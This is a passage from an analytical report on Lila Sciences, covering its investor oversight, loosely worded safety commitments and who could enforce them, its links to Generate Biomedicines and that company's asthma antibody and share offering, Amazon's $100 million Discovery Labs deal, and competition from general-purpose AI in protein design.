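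Outside investors' power to refuse Lila more money may be the strongest check on the company at present. It works only while Lila needs their money, and a $2 billion round, almost four times everything Lila had raised before, could remove that need for years. Investors in that round should therefore settle their board seats and information rights before they pay.

The case for concentrated control was stronger when Lila was small and secret. Lila no longer depends on Flagship alone for long-term investment, because a pension fund such as CalPERS can also wait many years for a return. The argument that concentrated control allows faster decisions is weaker too, because a bad decision can now hurt more people, including pensioners in Michigan and perhaps California.

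### Safety commitments and who could enforce them

For safety reasons, outside checks on Lila also matter to people who own no shares. Lila works on genetic medicines as well as materials, and a system that can design and test biological molecules could help someone make a harmful one, by accident or on purpose.

The Lila Sciences funding announcement credits the mix of investors with giving Lila the "values alignment to scale responsibly". It also offers customers "world class AI security", which probably means protecting their data and Lila's models from theft. Neither phrase commits Lila to testing a model before release, limiting what its laboratories will make, or allowing an outside inspection. A regulator can act against a company that makes false claims, but it would be hard to prove that Lila had failed to scale "responsibly".

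A more exact promise would still need someone to enforce it. Lila's board, which Afeyan chairs, could do so. Shareholders could replace the directors, but they would probably need Flagship's votes. Investors could write a safety rule into their contract and sue if Lila broke it, though most of them invested to see Lila grow. IQT has a different motive, since its government backers care about biological threats, but it is only one of more than twenty investors.

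Amazon may have more practical power over Lila than most shareholders do. It is Lila's main cloud provider and a customer, according to Faisal, and cloud contracts normally allow the provider to cut off a user who breaks its rules. Amazon also plans to let drugmakers, chemical companies and others run Lila's technology in their own Amazon accounts from the second half of 2027. The two companies will then have to decide which customers to accept and what those customers may ask the system to do, and both will earn more if they accept more customers.

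Some public rules apply to Lila whoever owns it. Federal law restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Since the 1970s, the city of Cambridge has regulated work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and laboratories there need the city's permission to do it. These rules are enforceable, but they were written with human researchers in mind. They control which materials a laboratory keeps and how it handles them, but do much less to control which designs an AI may produce or who may receive them.

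## How Lila relates to Generate Biomedicines and other Flagship companies

Generate Biomedicines is the Flagship company most like Lila. Flagship founded it in 2018 to design protein drugs with AI, and like Lila it runs a closed loop between its models and its own laboratories. But Generate works only on proteins and takes the best ones into clinical trials itself. Lila aims to build one system for biology, chemistry and materials, and leaves the later stages of development to others. "We aren't going to bring molecules into clinical trials ourselves," von Maltzahn told Hu (2025) in *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*.

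### How Generate designs a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes the order of the amino acids, so anyone who knows the order they want can write the DNA for it and have cells make the protein. Choosing the order is hard because there are 20 common amino acids, so even a short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible orders, far too many to try.

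Generate's best-known tool for this is Chroma, a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images. In training, Chroma's developers add random noise to the structures of known proteins until they are unrecognisable, and the model learns to remove the noise in small steps. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a protein structure that may never have existed in nature. Another part of the system picks a sequence of amino acids likely to fold into that structure. Users can set conditions, such as a symmetry or an overall shape. In *Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model* (2023), Ingraham and colleagues reported that Generate's scientists had made and tested 310 of these proteins. They determined the crystal structures of two, which matched the designs to within about the width of an atom.

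In the prospectus for its share offering, Generate Biomedicines (2026) calls its loop "design–build–test–learn". The table compares this loop with the one Lila used in its catalyst search.

| Step | Generate | Lila's catalyst search |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Models design proteins for a stated medical purpose | Statistical models rank metal mixtures, and a language model picks from the top |
| Make | Machines assemble DNA, and the laboratory produces the proteins | Machines deposit thin films of mixed metal oxides |
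| Measure | Miniaturised tests cover up to billions of molecules per cycle | An automated cell tests about 240 catalysts a week |
| Learn | Results improve the design models | Results retrain the statistical models |
| After a success | Generate or a partner runs clinical trials | A partner would develop the material |

The difference in the third row comes partly from chemistry. Generate's tests are multiplexed, which means they measure many molecules at once. This works for proteins because the DNA that encodes each one can also serve as its label, so scientists can mix a huge number together and then read the labels to see which ones worked. A metal oxide has no such label, so a machine has to make and test each one separately. Afeyan's hypothesis that larger-scale experiments will produce new abilities is therefore much more expensive to test in materials than in proteins.

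Generate also has a more modest version of Lila's idea that one system can serve many fields. When a method works, such as one for making an antibody bind more tightly, the company turns it into a "module" that it can apply to other drugs. The modules show that some lessons carry over from one protein to another. Lila is betting that lessons will also carry over between fields as different as antibodies and catalysts, and Generate's experience provides little evidence about that.

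### The asthma antibody

Generate's most advanced drug is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps set off inflammation in the airways. Another antibody, tezepelumab, already treats asthma by blocking TSLP, but patients need an injection every four weeks. Generate hopes that GB-0895 will need only two a year.

The claim rests on how tightly the antibody binds its target and how long it stays in the body. Binding strength is measured as the concentration at which half of the target is bound, so a lower number means tighter binding. Generate Biomedicines reports 106 femtomolar for GB-0895 and estimates that it binds twenty times more tightly than tezepelumab. The antibody's half-life is about 98 days, which would leave a little over a quarter of a dose in the body after six months. In the Phase 1 trial and earlier studies, it lowered several markers of inflammation,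 including the number of eosinophils, white blood cells involved in asthma. Generate describes the safety results as favourable.

These figures are promising, but they don't show that AI discovered a new kind of medicine. Tezepelumab had already shown that blocking TSLP helps patients, and Generate says it chose targets with well-understood biology for its first drugs to reduce risk. The long half-life depends on a change to three amino acids, called YTE, that had already worked in other antibodies. Generate credits its software with the tighter binding and with properties that make the antibody practical as a drug. Tighter binding may let a smaller amount of drug work for longer, but the binding measurement alone can't show that patients will have fewer asthma attacks.

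Generate is running two Phase 3 trials, the large studies regulators normally require before approval, to answer that question. They started in December 2025, and the first patient received a dose on 26 January 2026. Generate expects to finish enrolling patients by the first half of 2028, so final results are probably at least two years away. An earlier-stage trial is testing GB-0895 in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common and often fatal lung condition.

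GB-0895 is one of three proteins engineered by Generate that have reached human trials. Another of Generate's antibodies targets a virus that resisted the approved antibody treatments, but the company has paused its development for commercial reasons. Lila avoids this risk by leaving drug development to its partners, though it will usually have to share the gains from a successful drug.

### What investors paid

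On 26 February 2026, Generate priced 25 million new shares at $16 each. The sale raised $400 million, or $374 million after the underwriters' fees. The shares fell 21% on their first day of trading, to about $12.64.

Based on its share count at the end of March, Generate was worth about $2.05 billion at the offering price and $1.6 billion after the shares fell. The $8.5 billion valuation Lila was reportedly discussing in June is more than five times the lower figure, though Lila has no drug in trials. Investors may think a system for all of science could earn far more than a protein company. Their estimate is also harder to prove wrong, because Lila has no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial with results due in a particular year.

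### What passes between the sister companies

People are the clearest link between Lila and Generate. Molly Gibson co-founded both, Andrew Beam worked at Generate before Lila, and von Maltzahn has sat on Generate's board. Afeyan chairs Lila and controls the funds that hold Flagship's 49% of Generate. Gibson and Beam will have brought to Lila what they learned at Generate about running a closed loop, including which approaches failed. That knowledge can be valuable even if the companies exchange no data or software.

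Evidence of business between the two is much thinner. In the overview of its prospectus, Generate lists the drugmakers Amgen and Novartis and a cancer centre, Roswell Park, as collaborators, but does not mention Lila. An overview covers only what the company thinks matters most to investors, so a smaller arrangement could exist. But Generate calls its data proprietary and presents them as its main advantage over competitors, which would be a reason not to share them with Lila.

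The two companies could also become competitors. Lila works on antibodies, and a drugmaker that could buy antibody design from Lila might have less need for Generate. Flagship would gain whichever company made the sale, but Generate's other shareholders would gain only if Generate did. If von Maltzahn was on Generate's board while he was building Lila, he would have had access to Generate's confidential plans and a duty not to use them for Lila.

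Lila and other Flagship companies also share a supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Flagship and AWS say in Amazon's *Flagship Pioneering and AWS Announce Collaboration to Accelerate Drug Discovery* that their agreement follows AWS's work with Moderna and Lila. Flagship may get better terms by bringing AWS many customers, but sharing a supplier does not mean that Moderna and Lila exchange anything with each other.

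### Amazon and Lila's other customers

Lila's largest known contract is with Amazon. On 1 December 2026, at an AWS conference in Las Vegas, Amazon announced Discovery Labs, a programme worth up to $100 million in which its researchers will use Lila's AI and laboratories. It starts with four problems, which Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) lists as:

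- cooling for data centres that uses less energy;
- lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport;
- coatings that can seal packaging with heat;
- tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers.

*亞馬遜擬投1億美元 AI機器人找材料* (范, 2026), a Chinese-language report, reports nine projects in the first group. Researchers will look for safer and more efficient cooling liquids. The fuel work needs catalysts that turn plant and other biological material into fuel, which is close to what Lila has already done with hydrogen. The coatings are for plastic-free packaging.

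Amazon will count a material as a discovery only when it works in the real world. A coolant, for example, will have to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre, and even a catalyst that lasts 1,000 hours in a laboratory cell would not qualify yet. Many materials pass a laboratory test but then prove too expensive, wear out too fast or cannot be made in large amounts. Amazon's standard is stricter than Lila's own. According to Hu, Lila said in October 2025 that it had already made thousands of discoveries, but few of them can have faced a test like Amazon's.

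The test also fits Lila's plan to leave scaling up to its partners, because Amazon can try the materials in its own data centres and on its own packaging lines. If a material fails there and Amazon shares the result, Lila could train its models on data that its own laboratories can't produce.

Amazon will reportedly own what the programme finds. Faisal's account of a Reuters report includes a puzzling reference to a "perpetual licence", which leaves the kind of ownership unclear. 范 also cites Reuters and says that the intellectual property will belong to Amazon. 中财网's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026) attributes the same claim to the head of AWS's work with frontier AI startups. All three accounts may come from a single interview, and the announcement carried by Newsroom America does not address ownership. The claim is probably broadly right, but only the contract could show whether Lila keeps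 any rights.

If Amazon does own everything, the deal departs from Lila's usual plan of taking a share of later gains. The money would then be mostly a fee, and 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026) describes it as a payment for using Lila's platform. Lila may receive less than the $100 million maximum, and will presumably pay some of the money back to Amazon for cloud services.

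How the data is used may matter more to Lila than who owns the materials. The programme will collect experimental results in a central knowledge base so that researchers can use them on other problems, according to the Arabic-language البيان's *«أمازون» تستثمر 100 مليون دولار لتسريع اكتشاف المواد بالذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات* (2026). 范 reports that AWS and Lila are building a system that keeps different research teams' data apart. Both can be true if the knowledge base belongs to Amazon and other customers cannot see it. Neither account makes clear whether Lila may train its own models on the results.

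Lila has so far described most of its other customers only in general terms. It told Hu in 2025 that firms in energy, semiconductors and drug development were interested, but didn't name any. In a profile published by AWS, von Maltzahn says Lila is "establishing relationships" to build scientific agents for some of the world's most important research companies. Amazon is therefore the best evidence that outsiders will pay for Lila's work, though it isn't a typical customer, because it also sells cloud services to Lila and plans to offer Lila's technology to others.

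### Shared engine or one bet among several

Von Maltzahn's original reason for Lila was that he kept hiring the same teams for each new Flagship company. This suggests that Lila could come to serve the whole portfolio, with new companies renting its models and laboratories instead of building their own. He told Hu that some of Lila's discoveries would go to "startups that are on a Lila platform", and future Flagship companies would be obvious candidates.

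Flagship's recent decisions suggest that it is not building its other companies on Lila. It has its own AI unit, Pioneering Intelligence, and its own agreement with AWS. In October 2026 it merged three companies into the drugmaker Etcelera rather than into Lila. Its London lab, which starts with £100 million, will also create new companies. Generate has kept its own models and laboratories, although it was founded five years before Lila and so could hardly have been built on it.

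For now, Lila is best understood as one bet among several, though an unusually large one. Flagship has good reasons to keep it that way. A company that depended on Lila would suffer if Lila raised its prices, ran short of laboratory time or failed. Outside investors in a new company might also ask whether it had chosen Lila as the best supplier or because Flagship owned part of both. Keeping the companies separate also lets Flagship see whether Generate's specialised loop produces better drugs and whether Lila's general one can catch up.

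If several Flagship companies started paying Lila the same prices as outside customers, that would show that Lila saves them money or gives them something they couldn't easily build themselves.

### The challenge from general-purpose AI

Both companies were founded on the assumption that science needs specialised AI. OpenAI weakened that assumption in November 2026 when it reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

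The result most threatens companies whose main asset is a design model. Binding was the first ability Generate built into its platform, and a general model that any drugmaker can rent now has some of that ability. Generate has since moved on to harder problems, such as designing proteins that bind only under certain conditions. It also has a drug in Phase 3 trials, whose value depends on how patients respond, not on which model designed it. But the advantage of a specialised model could keep shrinking, and Generate may itself end up using general models for part of its work.

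Lila is less exposed in one way, because it already builds on a language model that others trained. When such models improve, Lila gets a better starting point at little cost. But its customers can use the better models too, and some may decide they need only a laboratory.

Lila's answer to the challenge from general-purpose AI is its laboratory. It told Hu that leadership in AI for science would depend on owning the largest automated laboratory, and it had signed a lease for 235,500 square feet in Cambridge. The learning agent beat a language model in the replay of Lila's catalyst search, which gives some support for Lila's position. A fairer test would let the language model learn from each round as well.

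Owning a laboratory may not be necessary, though. Amazon Bio Discovery, a drug-design service, sends work to outside laboratories such as Ginkgo Bioworks and Twist Bioscience, according to pharmaphorum's *Amazon launches its AI drug discovery platform*. Bayer is among the organisations trying it, and a project at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center used it to generate 100,000 candidate antibodies. OpenAI has formed an alliance with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which has its own laboratories. Lila also has rivals with a similar plan, such as Periodic Labs, which was founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers and raised $300 million in 2025.

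Customers can rent robots from many suppliers, but they can't easily get the results of experiments that other companies have paid for. Lila could collect such results across many fields, including the failures that scientists rarely publish, and use them to train models that nobody else could match. It needs customers' permission to include results from their experiments along with its own, and large companies with valuable secrets, including Amazon, have good reason to refuse or charge for it.
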